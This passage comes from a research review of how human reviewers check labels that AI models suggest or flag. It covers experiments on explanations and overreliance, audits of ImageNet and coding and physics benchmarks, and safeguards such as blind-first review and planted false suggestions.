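Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels*, studied a different kind of explanation, written by the language model that labelled the texts. A verifier model then used 150 measurements of the text, the label and the explanation to estimate which labels were most likely to be wrong. People relabelled those examples, so software chose what they checked, as it does when an interpretability tool flags examples.

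The researchers compared people who worked without help, people who saw the model's label, and people who saw both the label and the explanation. One task used SNLI, a dataset in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the other was to identify a text's stance. According to Megagon Labs, the company behind the study, people were most accurate on SNLI when they had both the label and the explanation. On the stance task, the three groups did not differ significantly.

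When the model was right, seeing its label made people more accurate, and adding the explanation improved their accuracy further. When it was wrong, seeing its label made them less accurate, and adding the explanation made no further difference. The explanations therefore helped people accept right labels but not reject wrong ones. Such explanations can still improve a dataset if the model is usually right, but they are less useful in a batch that a verifier has selected because the labels are probably wrong.

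An explanation can also change people's answers to questions with no certain right answer. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to judge whether short news extracts leaned left, right or neither. Participants answered first on their own and again after seeing GPT-4o's label with either a one-sentence explanation or a longer one in three points. Agreement with GPT-4o rose from 63% to 68% with the short explanations and from 59% to 75% with the long ones. People also became more confident, whether or not GPT-4o's label matched the publisher's usual classification.

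The odds that a person changed their answer were about three times higher with the long explanations. But this estimate depends on only 51 changes, and GPT-4o gave different labels in the two versions for 8 of the 60 articles. No group saw a label without an explanation, so the study can't show how much the explanations added. If the effect is real, it matters for pairs like the one with the mocking poem in OLMo 2's data, where a longer argument for swapping the labels could persuade reviewers on a question that the developer's policy should settle.

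### Why explanations often increase acceptance

Explanations can seem helpful merely because the AI is better at the task than the people it advises. In that case, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found this problem in earlier experiments, so they chose questions on which the AI and unaided people were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test.

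Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either words highlighted by LIME or one prepared by an expert. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with only the answer and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw highlights for the AI's answer. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the additional mistakes largely offset the additional correct decisions. Expert explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy either, although people tended to rate the system as more useful with them.

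The book reviews were a partial exception, because highlights improved accuracy by about 5% on the reviews that the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues note that most people could spot these mistakes unaided, and suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less after seeing such obvious errors.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. Overreliance is their term for undercorrection, or accepting wrong suggestions. An explanation should therefore reduce undercorrection if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. Highlighting words in a short review hardly makes checking easier, because the reader has to read the review anyway.

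Five studies with 731 people in total tested the idea. Participants had to choose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, whose accuracy was usually 80%, suggested an exit. Some participants also saw the AI's route, which always went through a wall if the suggested exit was wrong.

- In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how many wrong suggestions people accepted. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which are slow to solve by hand, it reduced the number.
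- A list of directions, such as "left, up, right", contained the same route but didn't help, because people had to trace it themselves.
- When the route turned blue after passing through a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw this version.
- People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each right answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

The last result differs from that of the emissions experiment, in which a bonus had no clear effect. A likely reason is that participants in the maze study were paid for every right answer, and anyone willing to trace the route could find the mistake.

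### When a written argument helps

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a case in which explanations made people more likely both to accept right answers and to reject wrong ones. They gave people LSAT questions with ChatGPT-5's answers, and chose the questions so that 60% of those answers were right.

| What people saw with the LSAT questions | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected the AI's wrong answers |
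|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

With ChatGPT-5's explanations, people were right 72.5% of the time, which is better than ChatGPT-5 alone, but they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes. Each group had only 20 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the overall advantage in accuracy was large and statistically significant. The expert explanations came from earlier work by Bansal and colleagues, where they hadn't helped, so the different result may depend on how the explanations were written as well as on the task.

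The same approach was less successful with visual puzzles, in which people had to find the missing panel of a pattern. People who saw explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 84.2% of the AI's right answers but corrected only 16.2% of the wrong ones. Those who saw probabilities from a different AI accepted 75.8% and corrected 37.5%. These differences were not statistically significant. If they are real, explanations raise acceptance of right answers by 8.4 percentage points but lower correction of wrong ones by 21.3, so they would be the better choice only if the AI were right more than about 72% of the time.

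A smaller puzzle study separated the effects of the answer and the explanation. Its 27 participants solved 37% of the puzzles alone and 50% after seeing the AI's answer. Adding a text or heatmap explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the best form of help depends on the task, possibly because a reader can check a logical argument against the question line by line but has more trouble matching a description of a visual pattern to the picture.

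### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

A tool can also help reviewers find relevant facts and let them draw the conclusion themselves. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Raters checked the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini. An AI assistant searched the web, quoted passages, reasoned about them, and gave a judgement with a confidence score. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this output.

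The researchers focused on 280 sentences the assistant was unsure about. The assistant was right on only about 60% of these, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right on 71%. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters.

| What raters saw | Assistant's judgement right | Assistant's judgement wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted passages | 79.3% | 64.0% |
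| Passages, reasoning and judgement | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two opposing arguments, each with a judgement | No significant change | No significant change |

The full output helped most when the assistant was right but did some of the greatest harm when it was wrong. The quoted passages alone helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This is plausible because a passage can be useful even if the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from it, since a rater who sees only the passage can reach a different one.

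The assistant still chose the passages, so it had some control over what the raters considered. Each quotation was guaranteed to match its web page, but the page could be unreliable or irrelevant. A tool that quoted only the evidence for its own answer could mislead people even without showing them that answer.

The benefit also disappeared as the raters gained experience. In a later round, unaided raters were right on 82.7% of the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. The quoted passages no longer improved raters' accuracy on the difficult sentences, and the full output with a confidence score made them less accurate than when they worked unaided. A developer who tests a review screen only on new reviewers could therefore choose a design that makes them less accurate once they have experience.

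Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied what happens when people have both evidence and an explanation. Their 208 participants decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. With one click, they could open two documents that the AI had used. Some also saw a written explanation of either the verdict or the AI's uncertainty.

People used 32–39% of the wrong verdicts, with no significant difference between the groups, perhaps because nearly everyone looked at some of the evidence. But the written explanations led people to check less of it. Of the people who had one, 55–57% opened every document, compared with 83% of those who didn't. This could matter more when an explanation leaves out the passage that contradicts it.

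### Is an attribution evidence?

These experiments use "explanation" for two different things. Some explanations report what led a model to its answer, and such a report can be accurate even when the answer is wrong. Others contain evidence about the answer itself, which a person can check without knowing anything about the model. The routes in the mazes are evidence of this second kind, because an exit is right if a route reaches it without crossing a wall.

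A feature attribution describes the model. In the census experiment, a long bar for marriage meant that marriage had greatly raised the model's score. It didn't show whether marriage is a good guide to income, let alone whether this person earned more than $80,000. The document with the survey's income figures contained evidence about how well marriage predicts income, and workers who knew those figures could use them to criticize the chart.

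In the mocking-poem pair, too, an attribution map could highlight the insults in the accepted reply, which might save the reviewer time. But the reviewer can read the insults without the map, and the strength of the highlighting doesn't show whether the developer's policy allows them. Showing the relevant sentence of the policy beside the reply would give the reviewer better evidence.

Other interpretability tools give the reviewer different amounts to check:

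| Tool | What the reviewer can check without the model | What the reviewer has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | The highlighted words | That these words affected the output |
| Training-data attribution | The other training example and its label | That this example influenced the model |
| Probe | Only the flagged example itself | That the activations indicate the named property |
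| Sparse autoencoder | Whether the text contains the named concept | That the feature was active and its name is accurate |

Training-data attribution comes closest to providing evidence, because the reviewer can inspect the example it retrieves, as in CINCER. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues compared similar labelled examples with feature attributions on a version of the census income task. People did best when the AI's advice came with similar examples, less well without any advice, and worst when the advice came with feature attributions. The software chose the examples for their similarity to the profile, not their influence on the model, so the result supports showing people real examples but doesn't show that influence scores are a good way to choose them.

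None of these experiments showed reviewers a probe score or the name of a sparse-autoencoder feature, so they didn't test how either affects reviewers. When flagged text looks harmless, as Anthropic's role-play requests do, a more detailed account of the activations would give the reviewer more information about the model but nothing they could check. With a retraining experiment, the reviewer could compare replies from models trained with and without a group of such examples and judge whether the change was an improvement, without having to interpret the activations.

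## Audits of real datasets that began with a model's disagreement

An audit looks for mistakes that are already in a dataset. A model predicts an answer for every example, people recheck the examples where the prediction differs from the existing label, and the auditors revise the dataset or the scores that depend on it. Audits can therefore show what kinds of errors occur in practice and how often a flagged label is wrong. Many of the experiments with reviewers can't show this, because researchers decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong. However, most audits share the weakness of discrepant analysis, because nobody rechecks the examples on which the model and the label agree.

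The models in these audits flagged examples through their answers rather than their internal activity, but the people who check the flags have much the same task in both cases.

### Confident learning and ten test sets

A test set is the part of a dataset that researchers hold back to measure how well a model works, and they normally treat its labels as correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for errors in ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. They chose the examples to check with a method called confident learning:

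1. A model predicts the label of each example without having trained on that example's own label. One way to arrange this is to train on most of the data and predict the labels of the rest, then repeat with a different part left out.
2. From these predictions, the method estimates a table, Q, with a row for each existing label and a column for each possible true label. Every entry is a share of the dataset, such as the share that consists of cheetahs labelled "tiger".
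3. The diagonal of the table contains the correct labels, so the estimated share of errors is ρ = 1 − Σᵢ Qᵢᵢ.
4. The method ranks the examples by nearly the same margin as CINCER, which is large when the model strongly prefers another label. It flags the top ρ × n, where n is the size of the dataset.

If the diagonal adds up to 0.94 in a set of 10,000 photographs, the method flags 600.

The method assumes that the chance of a labeling mistake depends only on the true category. This is partly reasonable, since people are more likely to mistake a tiger for a cheetah than for a CD player, but within a category, unusual pictures are presumably harder to label than typical ones. Leaving out an example's own label also doesn't expose errors the model learned from similar examples with the same mistake.

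Northcutt and colleagues showed each flagged example to five workers on Mechanical Turk, except in two very large datasets, where they checked a sample. The workers saw the existing label and the model's predicted label, with clear examples of both categories. They could choose either label, both, or neither. An example counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose the existing label. This confirmed 51% of the flags on average, from 15% for a set of handwritten digits to 90% for a set of sound recordings.

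For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the workers checked 5,440 flagged images:

| Majority verdict | Images |
|---|---|
| Existing label is right | 2,524 |
| Model's label is right | 1,428 |
| Both are right | 597 |
| Neither is right | 293 |
| No majority | 598 |

54% of these flags were right by the researchers' definition, but the model's suggested label was the right replacement for only 26%. A developer who replaced all the flagged labels with the model's suggestions, as in the OLMo 2 experiment, would have corrected 1,428 labels and made 2,524 correct labels wrong.

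The share of flags that an audit confirms also depends on how it defines an error. In a set of IMDB film reviews, the researchers counted 725 of 1,310 flagged labels (55%) as wrong, but the workers reached no majority on 552 of those. If an error required a majority for the other label, the audit would have confirmed 13% of the flags.

### What experts found among the unflagged images

Northcutt and colleagues estimate that at least 3.3% of the labels in the ten test sets are wrong, a lower bound because the workers saw only flagged examples. To find out how many errors they had missed, the researchers had experts review 1,934 ImageNet images, about half of them unflagged. The experts spent an average of 67 seconds on each image, compared with five seconds for the workers.

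| | Existing label | Model's label | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged images, workers | 57.9% | 24.7% | 11.1% | 6.4% |
| Flagged images, experts | 58.7% | 17.7% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| Unflagged images, experts | 84.0% | 3.2% | 9.1% | 3.7% |

Flagged images were 2.6 times as likely as unflagged ones to have a wrong label, so the tool helped show where to look. But 89% of the images were unflagged, and 16% of those were also mislabeled. These errors raised the estimated error rate for ImageNet from 6% to about 20%, so the tool had missed more than two thirds of the errors.

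Both labels were valid for over half of the missed errors, and many developers would consider these minor. But the experts preferred the model's second choice for 3.2% of the unflagged images, or about 1,400 images. The tool therefore missed about as many clear replacements as the workers found.

The workers chose the model's label more often than the experts did, and the experts more often chose neither. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but Northcutt and colleagues suggest that the experts knew of a better label that wasn't on the screen. The audit can't separate these explanations because every reviewer saw the model's label.

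The flagging model may also have influenced a well-known result of the audit. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on the images workers relabelled. NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first. The researchers suggest that large networks learn annotators' systematic mistakes more thoroughly. But a ResNet-50 had supplied the flags, so the comparison used only images on which that network rejected the old label and people accepted its alternative. ResNet-50 rose to second place, and ResNet-18 probably benefited from being closely related to it. The parsers in the grammar experiment had a similar advantage when researchers scored them on corrected versions of their own output. Removing the errors from the whole ImageNet test barely changed the ranking of the 34 models.

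### ImageNet's original labels were suggestions too

When a model's prediction differs from an ImageNet label, the label may not reflect a considered human judgement. ImageNet's creators searched for each category's name in image search engines and used the search term as the proposed label for every picture returned. Workers then saw a grid of pictures with a description of the category, and selected the pictures that contained the category. They could reject a proposed label but didn't see the alternatives.

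For *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues collected the existing label and the top five guesses of ten models for each of 10,000 ImageNet images, then asked new workers about each label separately. For nearly 40% of the images, the workers accepted some other label at least as often as the existing one. They accepted as many as ten labels for some pictures that seemed to contain only one object.

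Another group of workers saw the most popular labels for each image side by side and had to choose one for each object. They selected far fewer labels, and their choice for the main object matched the ImageNet label for only about 80% of the images.

ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and its original workers, when shown a terrier and the name of one breed, had little reason to say no. The wording of the question therefore affects how informative the answer is. A reviewer asked to approve or reject a swap in a preference pair is in a similar position to those workers, while a reviewer asked to choose the better reply must compare the two.

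Offering alternatives doesn't remove the models' influence, since a label that none of the ten models guessed could appear only if it was already the existing label. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new human labels for the same test images with a more careful procedure. Some models predicted the new labels better than the original labels did, which suggests that those models had become more accurate than the original labels. But recent improvements in models were substantially smaller on the new labels than on the old ones, so part of the apparent progress came from matching quirks of the old labels.

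### Labels that people forgot to add

ImageNet's workers accepted too many labels, but routine annotators can also leave labels out. For *WhoSaidIt*, researchers rechecked a selection from about 195,000 short texts that language experts at Duolingo, a language-learning company, had labelled for what each reveals about the speaker. For eight of the nine labels, *WhoSaidIt* reports a precision above 0.9, meaning that more than 90% of the labels people had applied were right. Recall, the share of deserved labels that people had applied, was often only about 0.5.

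Rereading the labelled sentences would have found few of these errors, because the problem was missing labels. A model can quickly search all the unlabelled sentences, so its flags are useful for finding omissions.

However, the figure of 0.5 probably exaggerates how much the annotators missed. The researchers rechecked about two sentences on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with the existing label for every one on which it agreed. Suppose annotators had found 900 of 1,000 vegetarian speakers and the model found the other 100. A sample containing all 100 omissions and 50 of the correct labels would show a recall of 33%, when the true figure is 90%.

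The criterion also changed between the two rounds. GPT-4o helped the researchers write more detailed guidelines, which extended "adult" to professional, financial and civic responsibilities. Leaving a sentence about a mortgage unlabelled would have followed the old guidelines but counted as a missed label under the new ones.

The published figures are also hard to reconcile. Cohen's kappa between the old and new labels was only 0.23 for "male" and 0.17 for "female", although these were the two labels with recall above 0.8. If precision was above 0.9, kappa should be around 0.8. The audit shows that people overlooked real cases, but its estimate of how many should be treated with caution.

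### Search results with and without the model's help

The audits of ImageNet and Duolingo's texts had no comparison group that worked entirely without a model, but an evaluation at TREC did. TREC is a series of contests for search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where assessors grade passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (devoted to answering the query). *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of using assessors against grades from GPT-4o alone.

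They used each set of grades to rank 77 entries from 19 teams. They then used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how closely each ranking matched the one based on GPT-4o's grades.

| How assessors worked | Queries | Tau, all queries combined | Tau, average for one query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded every passage without help | 27 | 0.890 | 0.553 |
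| Never saw passages that GPT-4o graded 0 | 29 | 0.885 | 0.616 |
| Never saw those passages, and saw GPT-4o's grades for the rest | 30 | 0.867 | 0.718 |

The first change lets the model choose which examples people check, and the second adds suggested labels. For a single query, agreement with GPT-4o rose at both steps. A tau of 0.553 means the two rankings put about 78% of pairs of entries in the same order, and 0.718 means about 86%.

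Anchoring is a likely reason for the second increase. The first may be partly automatic, because TREC's usual scoring counts ungraded passages as irrelevant, so the model's zero grades are accepted without review. But the three groups covered different queries, the assessors chose their own, and some of the difference could be due to chance.

Across all queries, the model's help made no clear difference. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's grades can replace manual ones for ranking systems, and that having people work with the model brought no obvious benefit. This is reasonable for a contest, since grading every entry equally generously doesn't change their order.

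The individual grades may still not be good enough for training. GPT-4o and the unaided assessors both gave the top grade to 263 passages, but GPT-4o also gave it to 384 that the assessors placed one grade lower. A model trained on GPT-4o's grades would learn the more generous standard. No second assessor graded the same queries, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement goes beyond the usual difference between two people.

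Sometimes the model's grade was probably right. For a query about why cancer rates are higher on "the east coast", an assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people with Eastern European Jewish heritage. GPT-4o graded it 0, and Upadhyay and colleagues agree with that grade. The assisted methods removed about 40% of all passages before assessors saw them, and either method would have removed this one. That would have done no harm, but neither method provides a record that would distinguish this passage from a relevant one the model had wrongly hidden.

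### When the model was right and the answer key was wrong

By 2026, leading models were good enough that their failures on a benchmark (a standard test with an answer key) often pointed to faults in the benchmark. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to recheck six physics benchmarks. On four of them, the physicists reviewed the 250 questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. They attributed 143 of the failures to a faulty question or reference answer, 95 to the grading software, and only 12 to clear mistakes by the model.

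Readers can confirm some of the faults without trusting the model or the reviewer. One question asked for the value of (1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄). A cosine is never greater than 1, so the result can't be negative, and the answer key's value of −√2 must be wrong. The model's answer was 2 − √2.

Other cases depended more on judgement. The reviewers saw the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review, so their verdicts weren't blind. Two people reviewed 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56. In 22 of those, one reviewer attributed the error to the model and the other didn't. A third review settled each case, but the design can't show how often the AI's review influenced the result.

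The other two benchmarks, CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, provide better evidence because experts checked 106 questions regardless of how the model had answered. They were instructed to outline their own approach before reading any reference solution, and they found faults in 51 of the questions. The official answers to CritPt are not public, so the experts worked out their own, with AI tools available. GPT-5.6-Sol matched the experts' answers 83% of the time on 56 questions in their original wording, compared with its published score of 32% on the full set of 70. The gap is far too large for the 14 missing questions to explain.

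Coding benchmarks have similar faults. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems, each with software tests that a solution must pass. Three engineers had reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one and found serious faults in 59%, which the first review had missed. In one problem, the tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, so a working solution with a different name would fail.

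A model's answers can also change what an answer key accepts. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished physics problems. After the final runs, an automated analysis of the answers showed that two questions hadn't fully specified their conventions. The researchers revised the key to accept the conventions the agents had used. That is fair if a physicist could reasonably have chosen the same ones, but the agents' answers determined which alternatives the researchers considered. Each problem is worth two percentage points, so such decisions can affect a top score of 98%.

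### Did anyone check the answers that the model passed?

The audits differ greatly in how they treated items that gave no sign of trouble:

| Dataset | Items that people rechecked | Items outside the audit |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5,440 flagged images and 1,000 unflagged ones | About 43,600 |
| Four physics benchmarks | 250 that GPT-5.6-Sol failed | 252 that it passed |
| CritPt and CMT-Benchmark | 106, whatever the model answered | 14, for lack of suitable experts |
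| SWE-bench Verified | 138 that o3 often failed | 362 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 that software flagged | 445 |

As in discrepant analysis, reviewing only the failures can raise a model's score but never lower it. Ansari and colleagues removed 86 of the 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, one of the four benchmarks, as faulty, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47% to 79%. Removing 86 sound questions that the model had failed would have raised its score to about 82%, so the rise is not separate evidence that the removed questions were faulty. The score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was not used to select the questions, also rose, from 47% to 76%, but two models can fail the same questions because the questions are difficult.

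Models also pass items they shouldn't. OpenAI's reviewers had judged some SWE-bench Verified tasks almost impossible to solve from the instructions, yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one case, its written reasoning included a memorized detail from the release notes of the software it was supposed to fix. OpenAI concluded that models had been trained on some of the solutions, and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

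OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice after a second audit. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Software selected 286 tasks using the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. Five engineers then judged each task before seeing the software's analysis. They named weak tests, which let an incomplete solution pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. A parallel review, in which AI agents investigated and a researcher made the final decision, found this fault in only 4.1%. A review of models' failures would tend to miss weak tests because they raise models' scores.

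Checking failures first still makes sense when answers are hard to guess. If a model and a physicist work separately and both get a long decimal number wrong, they are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong number. A match is strong evidence that both are right. The evidence is weaker if the answers aren't independent, and some contributors to TheoPhysEval used AI tools to help solve their own problems.

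The argument also fails when there are few possible answers. One faulty physics question gave three options for an electron's travel time but no information for calculating it. GPT-5.6-Sol objected that the question had no answer, so it failed the question, which then went to a reviewer. If it had guessed, it would have had a one in three chance of passing, in which case nobody would have rechecked the question. A preference pair, such as those in Dolci, has only two possible labels, so a model and a label that are both wrong always agree. Checking unflagged examples is therefore more important in audits of preference data than in audits of physics problems.

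Checking a sample of unflagged examples needn't take long. At 67 seconds per image for each of two experts, checking the 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images took roughly 37 hours of work and more than tripled the estimated error rate.

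## Trials of ways to keep the reviewer's judgement independent

Checking unflagged examples is one safeguard against a reviewer seeing only what the model flags and agreeing with what it suggests. Researchers have also tried warning reviewers, asking them to answer before they see the suggestion, planting false suggestions, and taking flags from a second model. These trials used tasks such as reading X-rays and scoring teaching videos. None used flags from a probe, a sparse autoencoder or training-data attribution, so a developer has to judge how far the results apply to labels proposed by such tools.

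### Warning people about anchoring

Warning the reviewer takes almost no effort. It leaves the first three decisions unchanged and is meant to make the reviewer more careful about acceptance. Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, tested a warning on six analysts who assigned 13 topics to passages from school improvement plans. In the warning, they explained anchoring, told the analysts that earlier research had found it among people who saw such suggestions, and asked them to be "extra critical".

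| | No suggestions | Suggestions | Suggestions and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 54.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Agreement between analysts (kappa) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Words labelled per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

Suggestions raised agreement with the model by 19 points, and the warning reduced that increase by only two. The analysts worked fastest after the warning, which may mean they took no extra care, or may reflect practice, since they reached that condition last. Some had also read the warning in an earlier stage, before they worked without it, which would make any effect of the warning harder to detect. One paragraph of advice didn't remove the suggestions' effect, but the study is too small to show that warnings never help.

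In the earlier stage, three pairs of analysts each drew up a list of topics, which amounts to setting the criterion. For the unaided pair, 4 of 15 topics matched the model's list, compared with 3 of 8 for the pair who saw the model's list and 7 of 11 for the pair who saw it with the warning. Two people per list is too small a sample to prove much, but nothing suggests that the warning protected this decision either.

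### Asking for a blind label first

A stronger safeguard is to hide the tool's suggestion until the reviewer has recorded their own label. The reviewer then makes the third decision, proposing a label, without seeing the tool's answer, and has already committed to an answer when making the fourth. *WhoSaidIt* used this order for batches of more than 10,000 texts, so it is practical on a large scale.

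Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested blind-first review on 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's flags at once, and eight saw them only after giving a provisional diagnosis. The first group accepted 71% of the flagged findings and the second 65%. On findings where experts usually agree, the blind-first group was more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). With so few people, gaps this small could be due to chance. If they are real, blind-first review improves overall accuracy when the tool is wrong more than a third of the time. In the 1,000-label example, 47% of the flags were wrong.

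After seeing the AI's answers, the radiologists revised only 70 of 10,560 findings, which was about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with it. People can apparently become attached to their own first answers too, so a developer who wants to benefit from good suggestions should probably send disagreements to another person instead of relying on the reviewer to reconsider. Blind-first review took about as long on average (191 seconds per X-ray against 189), but the radiologists who used it found the AI less useful.

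The order also matters outside medicine. In an experiment with 312 people, *Bias by Necessity* (2026) compared showing a number before the information needed for an estimate with showing it afterwards. Seeing the number afterwards reduced its influence but didn't remove it. On a scale from 0 (copying the number) to 1 (ignoring it), people averaged 0.51 when they saw it first and 0.68 when they saw it afterwards.

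### Other devices that force reflection

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three ways to keep people's judgement independent of an AI's suggestions. One group of participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, another had to wait 30 seconds for it, and a third saw it only after clicking a button. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements.

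| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion with a forcing device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The devices reduced undercorrection by 0.36 standard deviations and raised correct answers to these questions by 0.66 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small and medium effects. The three devices did not differ significantly. People who never saw the AI still did much better on these questions, so the devices only partly offset the harm from seeing it.

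Overall accuracy barely changed. Judging from the averages, when the suggestion was correct, people were right about 72% of the time with an ordinary screen and about 67% with a device, so the devices also led people to reject more correct suggestions. Whether the devices are worth using depends on how often the tool is wrong.

Participants rated the systems with devices as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64 without them). Those who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong, so a developer who chose the most popular review screen could easily choose a bad one. The devices helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than they helped the rest. On questions the AI got wrong, the first group's share of fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11%. The other group's share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

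Waiting 30 seconds for each of the 30,000 pairs that Xiao and Aranguri swapped would add 250 hours. Extra work can also backfire, as the required corrections did in the emissions experiment.

A developer might instead add an "unsure" button, but reviewers may not press it. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying people for accuracy raised the rate with advice to only 7%, although it also made them override the advice more often.

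### Planting known false suggestions

A developer can also mix suggestions known to be wrong into the reviewer's queue and directly measure how often the reviewer accepts them. This shows whether the reviewer is really making the final decision, though it doesn't return any decisions to people.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) combined planted errors with blind-first review. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, then saw an AI's scores and rated how far they agreed with each. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points away on a five-point scale, and 26 of these were suitable for analysis. The reviewers disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the correct ones. They disagreed with 29% of the planted scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

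When the experts caught an error, they mostly kept their own score. They revised 21% of their scores after a planted wrong suggestion and 17% after a correct one. A developer who looked only at the final labels would therefore have learned little about whether the experts noticed the errors, and should ask them separately whether they agree with the suggestions.

In the 1,000-label example, the lenient reviewer accepted 68 of 95 flags, so the tool appeared to be right 72% of the time. Suppose that the developer plants 50 false flags and the reviewer accepts 20 of them, or 40%. If the reviewer accepts every correct flag, and R is the number of correct flags, then

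68 = R + 0.4 × (95 − R)

which gives R = 50, the true number. With only 50 plants, the acceptance rate is uncertain by about 14 points either way, so R could be anywhere from 37 to 58. Even that rough answer is better than 68.

The calculation works only if reviewers are as likely to accept the planted errors as the tool's real ones. One way to approach this is to vary how hard the planted errors are to detect. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) planted eight defects in an AI's data analysis. Five were visible in the text, and the reviewer could find the other three only by checking a claim against its evidence.

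Planted errors can also show whether a reviewer failed to look or failed to understand. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had a Claude model check financial drafts, each with at most one planted wrong figure. The model caught a third of the errors when it could look up one line of the accounts and all of them when it could look up nine, so it missed errors only where it hadn't looked. More time would help a reviewer like this, but one who looks and still approves the error needs clearer rules.

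The cost is the reviewer's time on made-up cases. The developer must also keep the planted labels out of the training data.

### Flags from a second model

A second model can flag examples that the first one missed. But a model is still choosing the examples, so the benefit depends on how much the two models' errors overlap.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, because different systems caught different errors. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which also add up when a reviewer combines several systems' lists.

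Dong and colleagues found the same mixture of shared and separate errors when they replaced Google's Gemini with an OpenAI model. Gemini scored the videos' visual qualities 0.67 points too high on average, while the OpenAI model scored them only 0.06 too high. But both scored factual accuracy too high, Gemini by 0.83 points and the OpenAI model by 0.66. Comparing the two models would have exposed much of Gemini's general leniency but not their shared leniency on factual accuracy.

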